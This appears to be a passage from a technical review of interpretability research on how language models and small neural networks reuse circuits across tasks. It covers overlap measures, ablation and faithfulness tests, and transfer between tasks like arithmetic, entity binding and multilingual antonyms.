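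A feature can do the same job even when the model uses the result differently. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. They also feed later features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features that respond to the type of expression help the model reach 27. The adding units in the common-sum layout work in much the same way.

### The same question in three languages

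Lindsey and colleagues also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. Ten is therefore closer than 20 to the number of features that all three answers depend on.

They tested whether the parts do the same job in each language by swapping features. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, for all three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. A third swap changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The word's meaning, the relation applied to it and the output language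 therefore depend on features that researchers can change separately. As in the study of months and sums, the signals had to be unusually strong. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in the English prompt before the answer changed.

To see how common this is, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in their translations. For each pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard index of the two sets of active features and compared it with the index for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. In GPT-2, by contrast, the two tasks shared fewer important heads in larger models. These results needn't conflict, because the first compares features across translations of the same text, while the second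 compares heads across two different tasks. The translation measure also records only which features are active, so it can't show whether the larger model reuses more of its computations.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can miss interactions that work by changing where heads attend. One such interaction connects the antonym features to the features for "large", an important step in this circuit. The examples show that a commercial model reuses circuits across tasks, but not how common this is.

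### A vocabulary of reusable circuits

If circuits often reuse parts, researchers could catalogue those parts instead of analyzing each task from scratch. *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes such a catalogue, which it calls a "modular circuit vocabulary". Each entry is a small group of connected components with an explanation of what it does, and a method called ModCirc searches a model for suitable entries. In one example from a medical model, the same components identify a patient's symptoms whether the task is to diagnose, recommend treatment or write a summary. The paper also sets out five criteria for a good vocabulary and reports clear patterns of reuse across tasks.

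Such a catalogue saves work only if its explanation of a part still holds in the next task, and the GPT-2 results show that it may not. The description "copies information from the position it attends to" fits the mover heads well in the name, colour and capital tasks. The inhibition heads steer attention away from wrong answers in the name task, but in the colour task they are active without doing anything useful. Someone who relied on the catalogue's description of the inhibition heads would expect the model to be much better at naming colours than it is.

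## Overlap between circuits of unrelated tasks in language models

In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for two copying tasks share 78% of their heads. This overlap is evidence about copying only if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap less. Researchers have recently compared circuits for tasks as different as adding numbers, choosing between "is" and "are", and answering science questions. In one study, the circuits consisted largely of the same components, while in two others they overlapped little. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers defined and tested the circuits.

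### Circuits that recur across prompts but are not specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured the specificity gap for each task's circuit. They also tested whether the circuit was consistent, meaning that most of the same parts matter from one prompt to the next within a task. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
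- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing a sentence with the right name
- answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- answering easy multiple-choice science questions
- answering harder ones

A task's circuit consists of the parts of the model that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. Whole components and individual MLP neurons were analyzed separately. The scores came from two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient in the EAP formula with a signal from a modified backward pass.

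| Parts | Scoring method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component circuits were highly consistent but hardly task-specific. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The gap was larger with RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

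Consistent circuits are of little use unless they are also specific to a task. A method that returned the same components for every prompt of every task would produce perfectly consistent circuits, but they would not describe how the model performs any one task.

The contrast remained when Li and Subramani held the ablated parts at their average activity instead of setting it to zero. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

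### MLP blocks in every circuit

MLP blocks account for most of the overlap between component circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, and 14 of these are MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of all components. The circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and each of the other circuits contains more than half of them. Ablating any of these circuits therefore switches off most of the model's MLP blocks, which would probably make the model fail at almost any task.

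In the Gemma models, the size of the circuits makes a high overlap nearly unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads. A circuit made of the top 10% of these components has about 24, and more than 90% of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. The measured values in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for logic and for choosing a name were identical. This overlap is almost no evidence of whether the two tasks are similar.

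The three attention heads common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B seem to have general roles. At the end of the prompt, one head places 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text, a pattern called an attention sink. Another places 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, with 34% on the digits in the addition task, 47% on the truth values in the logic task and 47% on the names in the name task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the body, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do. The second head may serve the same function in several tasks by retrieving the items the question concerns. Attention patterns alone can't establish this, and Li and Subramani did not patch the head's activity between tasks.

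Overlapping circuits could still differ in a few important components. To test this, they limited each circuit to components that appeared for every prompt. For each pair of tasks, they then separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and those found in only one.

Addition was the only task whose exclusive components mattered mainly to that task. Ablating them removed 95% of the model's accuracy at addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Some of these components may be errors of the scoring method, while others may help with a task without being enough to support it.

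### Neurons and sparse features

Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use all the same blocks without sharing any neurons. Most pairs of tasks seem to come close to this. The Jaccard index of their neuron circuits was at most 0.19 for every pair except the two sets of science questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

A task's neuron circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical prompt, but with EAP-IG, ablating it removed about 49% more of the models' normal accuracy than ablating the same number of random neurons. The corresponding difference for component circuits was 56%. Similarly, in the adder that Feucht and colleagues found, 28 neurons wrote most of the information about the sum. A small recurring group of neurons can account for much of a task's computation, while many of the other neurons involved vary with the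 numbers or words in the prompt.

Superposition might explain the overlap between component circuits and the inconsistency of neuron circuits. Two tasks that use different features in one MLP block will appear to share the block. A single feature may spread over many neurons, so the highest-scoring neurons could vary even if the same feature matters each time. If so, circuits built from features might be consistent and specific to each task.

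Li and Subramani tested for overlap between the circuits of unrelated tasks in Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. The set for each of the model's 26 layers had about 16,000 features.

| Parts in Gemma-2-2B | Mean share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
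|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where the recurring share rose from 4% to 41%. The feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Using about four times as many features did not increase consistency on the three tasks tested.

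This is preliminary evidence against superposition as the main reason for the inconsistency. It covers only one model, and the features left up to 53% of the variance in a layer's activity unexplained. The experimenters kept the unexplained part intact when they ablated features.

As the name task shows, low consistency needn't mean that a model uses a different method for every prompt. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the highest-scoring features for each individual prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the wording of the template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The model may need different features for "Mary" and "Frodo" even if it selects both names by the same method.

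### What the overlap still reveals

The component circuits overlapped heavily in general, but those for the most closely related tasks overlapped most. The circuits for the two sets of science questions had a Jaccard index of 0.76 to 0.96. With RelP, the circuits for the question about colours also overlapped strongly with those for the science questions, at 0.46 to 0.86. The colour and science tasks have different subjects but the same multiple-choice format, which may explain the overlap.

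The choice of scoring method affected component circuits more than the choice of task did. The average overlap index was 0.23 between circuits from different methods and 0.56 between circuits for different tasks. EAP-IG included more components from early layers than RelP did. For neuron circuits, the choice of task had the larger effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap index of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks averaged at most 0.12.

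Researchers can use overlap between component circuits to help rank pairs of tasks if they use one method throughout, but high overlap alone is poor evidence that two tasks share a procedure. Merullo and colleagues' intervention on the inhibition heads is better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap they report.

### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues took their question from neuroscience. A set of regions in the human brain, often called the language network, responds to well-formed language but not to mathematics, music or reasoning about other people's thoughts. Researchers who study this network distinguish formal linguistic competence, which includes grammar and the meanings of words, from functional competence, which includes logic, knowledge of the world and following a story. Some neuroscientists dispute this division, and Hanna and colleagues do not take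 a side on whether it holds for the brain.

An earlier proposal held that language models might do better on functional tasks if they separated formal and functional abilities, as the brain seems to. Hanna and colleagues tested whether ordinary training already produces this separation by finding edge circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models. In a brain-like result, formal circuits would overlap heavily with each other and little with functional ones.

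Only the first part held. The median index of 0.11 covers all pairs of circuits, and formal circuits did not overlap especially heavily with each other. By this measure, the models had no single formal-language circuit.

On cross-task faithfulness, however, formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and functional circuits also did better on tasks of their own kind. Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks draw on a common set of mechanisms, but that no single task needs all of them. For example, if there were six mechanisms and each task needed three, two tasks might share only one, and each task's circuit could still partly perform the other task.

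### Arithmetic and language in the same models

Kisako and colleagues varied the wording and the required ability separately. Their spelling-out task, described earlier, uses the same expression but requires no calculation. Another task keeps the calculation but writes the expression in words instead of numerals.

In Qwen3-8B, how well one task's circuit worked on another task depended more on the ability required than on the symbols in the prompt. The circuit for calculations in numerals scored 0.53 on calculations written in words, close to the 0.57 for their own circuit. The circuit for calculations in words scored 0.61 on calculations in numerals, compared with 0.60 for the numeral circuit. But the numeral circuit scored only 0.40 on spelling out the same expressions, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit.

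Their three purely linguistic tasks were matching a verb to its subject, choosing between "he" and "she", and naming the category of something, such as "flower" for roses. The table shows averages of their cross-task faithfulness scores for circuits with 2.5% of each model's edges. "Calculation" covers the versions in numerals and in words.

| Model | Calculation circuits on the other calculation task | Calculation circuits on language tasks | Language circuits on calculation tasks | Language circuits on other language tasks |
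|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The scores for calculation circuits on language tasks support this well, since they are close to zero in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

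The results in the other direction are weaker. In the three Qwen models, language circuits performed calculations about as well as they performed each other's tasks. The category circuit in Qwen3-8B scored only 0.07 on matching verbs but 0.29 on calculations with numerals, almost half the calculation circuit's score of 0.60. It may contain general-purpose edges that calculation also needs. These results don't show that the three language tasks form a separate group in the Qwen models, although they do in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores for Qwen3-1.7B are harder to interpret because the intact model answered only 43% of the verb questions and 30% of the category questions correctly.

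Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure, so the study also looked for a circuit that parses both. In one task, the model picks the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it finds the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, each circuit scored at least 0.57 on its own task, but the expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences and the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions.

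This is evidence against a common parser, but the expression task is not a very sensitive test. Every other circuit scored between 0.30 and 0.47 on it, including the circuits for matching verbs and choosing pronouns. In the main analysis, Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". When they scored the whole answer, most of the language circuits did worse, which made the separation clearer.

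The circuits for calculating and for parsing expressions also performed poorly on each other's tasks, scoring 0.24 and 0.36 in Qwen3-8B. The models may not work out the order of operations as a separate step before they calculate. That would remove one reason to expect arithmetic and grammar to share a circuit.

### Why the studies disagree

Two of the studies reached different results on the same model, Gemma-2-2B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between the component circuits for every pair of tasks, but Kisako and colleagues found that the model's calculation circuits could not perform the language tasks at all.

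The measured overlap between two circuits can depend on whether components or edges are compared. Suppose a model has four components, numbered from first to last. Task A uses the edges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, while task B uses the edges from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The two circuits contain the same four components, so their Jaccard index for components is 1, but they share no edges, so their index for edges is 0.

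The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found in real models also included every MLP block, but they shared few edges. Their results therefore agree with those of Li and Subramani that circuits have MLP blocks in common. The overlap was low because Hanna and colleagues counted the connections to and from those blocks.

The second difference is between ablation and faithfulness. Suppose two tasks both need the same ten parts, and each also needs two parts of its own. Ablating either circuit removes the ten common parts, so both tasks fail and the specificity gap is zero. But if an experimenter leaves only task B's circuit intact, task A lacks two parts it needs and may fail completely. Both results would accurately describe the model, although the ablation result would suggest that the circuits are interchangeable and the faithfulness result would suggest that they are separate.

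Only addition clearly fits this example at the level of components, because the components exclusive to each of the other five tasks had no specific effect. Edges or neurons may distinguish those tasks instead.

Circuit size also affects how task-specific a circuit is, most obviously in the Gemma models, where a circuit of 24 components can include nearly every MLP block. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but at 5% and above, component circuits generally were not. Neuron circuits also became less specific as they grew. With EAP-IG, the gap fell from 29.4 points for the top 10% of neurons to 18.1 for the top 30%.

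The edge results depended less on circuit size. Kisako and colleagues found the same broad separation in Qwen3-8B whether they used 2.5% of the edges, 5% of the edges, or the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. Circuit size can therefore explain some extreme overlaps, but probably not the whole disagreement.

The choice of tasks explains less of the disagreement between the three studies. Three of the six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* were multiple-choice questions, which would raise their overlap. But the component circuits for addition and science questions also overlapped heavily, though these tasks share neither format nor subject. All three studies included arithmetic and still reached different conclusions about it.

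The choices of parts and test therefore seem to account for most of the disagreement. Researchers could check this by finding component, neuron and edge circuits for the same tasks in one model, then running both ablation and faithfulness tests on each circuit. If the explanation is right, component circuits should fail the specificity test even where edge circuits for the same tasks fail to transfer.

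### Several circuits within one task

All these comparisons assign one circuit to each task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao showed that a single circuit can hide two different mechanisms. They first mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks.

The two tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model is given text that puts a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then has to output what box D contains. The table shows the faithfulness of each circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it uses 5% of the model's edges.

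| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works well on both tasks, although neither separate circuit can perform the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. It therefore combines parts of the two circuits rather than being a new mechanism that serves both tasks. A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts in the dataset.

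The 28% also shows that two tasks can share many edges even when neither can be performed with the other's circuit. If all three circuits are the same size, the two separate circuits must have a Jaccard index of at least 0.16, compared with about 0.03 for two random circuits of that size.

Rai, Geva and Yao then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. The table combines the results from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

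| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. Entity binding accounts for 101 of these pairs, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. Transfer never failed for sequence completion.

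The 86 one-way transfers, the largest group, are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because one variant may need everything that another needs and something more. For example, Rai, Geva and Yao found a circuit for adding three numbers that also worked for adding two, while the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. Nainani and colleagues' variants of the name task fit this pattern, because their circuits contained the whole original circuit plus some added connections. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked for the other variant are stronger evidence.

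Some circuits were much less faithful on other variants of their task. In one version of entity binding, the prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, and the variants differ only in which object the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The Jaccard index between circuits was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and last. The model appears to depend partly on different edges for each position, although most people would call these variants the same task.

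The amount of overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits would transfer. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and somewhat lower, at 0.45, for pairs that did not transfer in either direction.

A model may also come to use more varied components across prompts for the same task as training proceeds. Li and Subramani followed circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B and measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that appeared for at least 95% of the task's prompts. This share was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens of training, depending on the task. It later fell to between 7% and 19% for addition. The model's accuracy at addition stayed near chance for most of training, so the decline doesn't show that it was learning several ways to add.

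To avoid merging different mechanisms, Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their algorithm scores every edge for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each group. It separated prompts from different tasks without using task labels. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants.

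For the other 129 pairs, the algorithm's groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. When the experimenters tested variants of a single task, they also told the algorithm how many groups to form, because its automatic rule produced too many. Researchers therefore can't yet rely on this method to find out how many mechanisms a task involves.

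## Whether shared parts predict transfer between tasks

It is plausible that related tasks share parts of a network, that learning one speeds up learning the other, and that the sharing causes the speedup, but each claim needs separate evidence. Learning one task could speed up another that uses different parts, and two tasks could share parts in a network that gained nothing from learning both. Even if tasks share parts and help each other, the help might come from something else.

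To test for transfer in the x-and-y network, an experimenter would train one copy on task A and then task B, train another copy on an unrelated task and then task B, and compare how many examples of B each copy needs. This doesn't require looking inside either copy. To test for sharing, the experimenter would ablate or patch parts of a trained network, which doesn't measure how fast the network learned. Li and colleagues tested for sharing in a model they didn't train further, so their result isn't evidence about learning.

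To show that shared parts cause transfer, an experimenter has to change those parts without changing the rest of what the network learned earlier. One way is to train two copies of a network on task A, ablate the adding units in one copy and an equal number of different units in the second, and then train both on B. If the adding units cause the transfer, only the copy without them should lose its advantage in learning B. Another way is to move the adding units into a new network and see whether it learns B faster.

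### Learning a new task through its cue

In the networks of Yang and colleagues, each task had its own cue, which sent a fixed pattern of input to the recurrent units. Adding and subtracting these patterns could make a network perform a task without that task's own cue. For example, this combination calls for a delayed response in the opposite direction to the stimulus:

Anti + (Delay Go − Go)

Driscoll and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to new tasks without training. The weights don't change, so the network must produce the response with parts it already has. But cue arithmetic doesn't identify those parts, and Driscoll and colleagues leave open why adding cues should recruit the right combination of dynamical motifs.

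They tested learning itself by training networks on tasks in sequence. In the first stage, a network learned a set of tasks with all its weights adjustable. In the second, they froze those weights and trained only the cue for a new task, MemoryAnti. In a network of 256 units, the cue is 256 numbers, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights. The table compares four versions of the first stage, with five networks each.

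| Tasks learned first | Relevant motifs already present | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti response and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti response and memory | About as fast and accurate as after 14 tasks |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Significantly slower, or failed |
| None | Neither | Significantly slower, or failed |

The networks that had learned DelayPro and MemoryPro are the most useful control. They had been trained on as many tasks as those that learned DelayAnti and MemoryPro, so the number of tasks alone can't explain the difference. Interpolating between cues also showed which parts each network reused for the new task. Networks that had learned DelayAnti and MemoryPro reused the DelayAnti fixed points while the stimulus was on and the MemoryPro fixed points when responding from memory. Networks that had learned DelayPro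 and MemoryPro reused the memory part but had to develop a different fixed point for the stimulus period.

This experiment comes close to showing that a shared motif causes transfer. But Driscoll and colleagues varied the earlier tasks, and networks trained on DelayAnti and DelayPro may differ in more than the anti motif. Ablating that motif between the two training stages would be a more direct test. Also, with its recurrent weights frozen, the network could do little except reuse what it had already learned, so the experiment can't show whether the same motifs would be reused if all the weights could change.

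For each of the 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on the other 14, then trained only a cue for the missing one. They also trained whole networks on each task alone. On nearly all tasks, the networks already trained on the other 14 improved faster at first than those trained on the task alone.

The exceptions partly matched what the networks' activity suggested. Three tasks had a period unlike any other. For the two matching tasks, training only a cue worked less well than training a whole network, but the third, ReactAnti, was easy to learn either way. A unique motif was therefore an unreliable sign of poor transfer.

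### Reusing recurrent weights through a control network

In a standard recurrent network, a cue can only add input and cannot change the connection strengths. In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues, 2024), a small network changes the strength of a larger network's connections during a trial. The larger network produces the output. Its recurrent weights are a sum of simple components, and the small network multiplies each component k by a signal sₖ between 0 and 1.

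In a simplified linear version with no input, activity along one component fades as

wₖ(t) = wₖ(0) e^(−(1 − sₖ)t/τ)

if sₖ stays constant. With a time constant τ of 10 steps, a component keeps all its activity after 20 steps if sₖ is 1, 37% if sₖ is 0.5, and 14% if sₖ is 0. The same weights can therefore hold a memory under one signal and let it fade under another.

Costacurta and colleagues also trained the system on tasks in sequence. The whole system first learned DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro. They then froze the larger network, which produces the output, and retrained only the small network on MemoryAnti. Only the small network received the task cue, so the system had to perform the new task with the larger network's existing weights.

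For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with the same kind of simple recurrent components and then retrained its input weights on MemoryAnti. Both kinds of network learned the first three tasks. The one with the control network reached high accuracy on the fourth more consistently, even though the ordinary network had more adjustable weights in the second stage.

The comparison shows that how a network can reuse old parts affects how well it learns a new task. But every network had already learned tasks with the relevant requirements, so the comparison doesn't show that the old parts were necessary. Testing that would require a control network trained first on unrelated tasks.

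### Moving one part of a transformer to a new operation

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, moved particular parts from one network to another. Their one-layer transformers learned modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, in this case 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. These networks often show grokking, which means they answer the training examples perfectly long before they can answer new ones.

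Furuta and colleagues trained a network on one operation until it generalised. They then froze either its embedding, which turns each number into a list of 128 values, or its body, the attention and MLP weights that combine the two numbers. They put the frozen part into a new network and trained the remaining weights on another operation. This is again training in sequence, but here the experimenters chose which part carried over.

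Transferring the embedding between addition and subtraction sped up learning, as did transferring the body between addition and multiplication. But transferring the embedding between multiplication and either addition or subtraction hindered learning, even when the training data contained 90% of all pairs of numbers. Whether one operation helped another depended on which part was transferred, so a single score for how related two operations are couldn't capture this pattern.

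The next table covers more complicated operations and shows the smallest share of the 9,409 possible pairs from which a network generalised. A dash means the network didn't generalise.

| New operation | No earlier training | Addition embedding | Addition body | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | – | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | – | 30% | 40% | 30% |
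| a² − b | 40% | 40% | 30% | – | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | – | – | – |

The bodies helped with the first two operations, which are close to ordinary addition and multiplication. Furuta and colleagues conclude that earlier training didn't speed up learning of higher-degree expressions and could prevent it. Their results for a² − b are an exception, since the network needed less data to learn it with a body trained on either addition or multiplication.

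An embedding trained on one operation can be worse for learning another than an untrained embedding. Networks learned addition, subtraction and multiplication even with a frozen random embedding, so freezing alone can't explain why the multiplication embedding hindered addition. Training on multiplication had presumably given the embedding features that suited that operation but made addition harder to learn.

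A failure to transfer is harder to interpret for the body. A frozen body from a network trained on subtraction didn't help a new network learn any of the three basic operations, including subtraction. A frozen part can therefore fail to transfer even when the task is the same. This may be because the body works only with the embedding it was trained with.

When a frozen part helps, there is strong evidence that it causes the benefit, because nothing else carries over from the earlier training. But as with the frozen recurrent networks, the experiment forces the network to reuse the part, so it doesn't show that the network would keep the part if training could change it.

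### Circuit overlap and arithmetic accuracy

Researchers studying large language models have mostly asked whether overlap between circuits predicts which problems a finished model can solve. These studies don't test whether learning one task helped the model learn another, because they don't control what the model learned or when.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions. They wrote each problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, a model's circuit was the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores at the end of the prompt. The corrupted prompts swapped the plus and minus signs.

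They scored each model's preference between its own answers to the original and corrupted prompts, even when those answers were wrong. Scoring the correct answer could have identified neurons that would support a correct calculation instead of the neurons the model was using, especially in formats where the model usually failed.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
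|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but well above the 0.005 expected for two random circuits of this size. An index of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that overlap across symbols, computer code and word problems was greatest among a small set of the highest-ranked neurons and fell as the circuits grew to include lower-ranked ones.

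The correlations across models are large but imprecise. With 13 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.92 for the English correlation. Several of the models come from the same families, so they aren't fully independent. The correlations also don't show that more similar circuits cause higher accuracy, since a generally better model might have both.

De Varda and colleagues compared problems within each model, which avoids the effect of differences between models. For each word problem, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. Higher totals were associated with correct answers, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The association was significant in 12, 11 and 9 of the 13 models, respectively. Models almost always failed when the digit circuit contributed little, and were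 more likely to succeed, though far from certain to, when it contributed a lot.

Harder problems might still lower both the circuit's contribution and the model's accuracy. After de Varda and colleagues adjusted for two measures of Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and two classifiers trained to predict correctness from its activity, the circuit's contribution still helped predict whether the answer was correct. In English it accounted for 11.0% of the variance, nearly as much as the 11.9% for uncertainty about the next token. In Spanish and Italian it accounted for about 5% and 6%, compared with 20% and 11% for uncertainty.

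They also patched the digit circuit directly. While a model read a problem with the signs swapped, they set the circuit's neurons to their activity on the original problem and measured how far the model's preference returned to its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference returned further on problems the model could solve, and this association was significant in 32. The effect of patching random neurons predicted correctness much less well.

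The patching shows that the neurons affect the answer, but that effect has only been correlated with correctness across problems. To test whether using the digit circuit makes the model more accurate, an experimenter would have to increase the circuit's contribution on word problems and see whether accuracy rises. Merullo and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted a few heads in GPT-2 and corrected its mistakes about colours.

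Two further checks in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that digits aren't special as a source of the reference circuit. When de Varda and colleagues chose samples so that 80% of the answers were correct in every format, a circuit found in any format predicted accuracy in all the others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. But a digit circuit found only from problems the model got wrong barely predicted accuracy on word problems. Overlap is therefore informative only if the reference circuit comes from a format the model handles well. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that even then, overlap doesn't identify the computation the neurons carry out.

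### Stable circuits within one task

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) looked for consistent circuits within a single task. Sun scored each edge's importance for two versions of the task and calculated the rank correlation between the scores. Circuit stability is the average of these correlations over pairs of versions.

In Gemma-2-2B, Sun compared 64 kinds of addition, with one to eight digits in each number. Circuits with correlations of at least 0.6 formed about five families. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from those with the longer number second, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum. Accuracy also differed, with the model getting 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

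However, different circuits don't always mean different accuracy. The model scored 69% when an eight-digit number came before a one-digit number and 71% in the reverse order, although these problems also fall into different families by Sun's definitions. The study is correlational, and Sun claims only a potential causal link between unstable circuits and failures to generalise.

In the logic task, parentheses don't change the answer to an expression that contains only "not", "true" and "false", but the model phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy was more stable. Different circuits can therefore accompany either poor generalisation or a distinction the task requires, and a researcher has to know the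 task to tell which to expect.

Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the circuits directly, so it doesn't show that the greater stability caused the better answers.

### Interference between similar tasks

Tasks that transfer well do not necessarily train well together. In computer vision, Standley and colleagues found that the benefit of learning one task before another poorly predicted the benefit of learning both at once (*Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, 2020).

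A shared weight can help a network learn a second task and still prevent it from doing both tasks perfectly. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which should be 1 for task A and 0.8 for task B. Learning A first moves w from 0 to 1, so it then has to move only 0.2 to reach B's value instead of 0.8, but that move overwrites the value that was right for A. If the network instead trains on both tasks equally and minimises the squared error, w settles at 0.9, which is slightly wrong for each. A network can avoid this compromise only if it can treat the two tasks differently.

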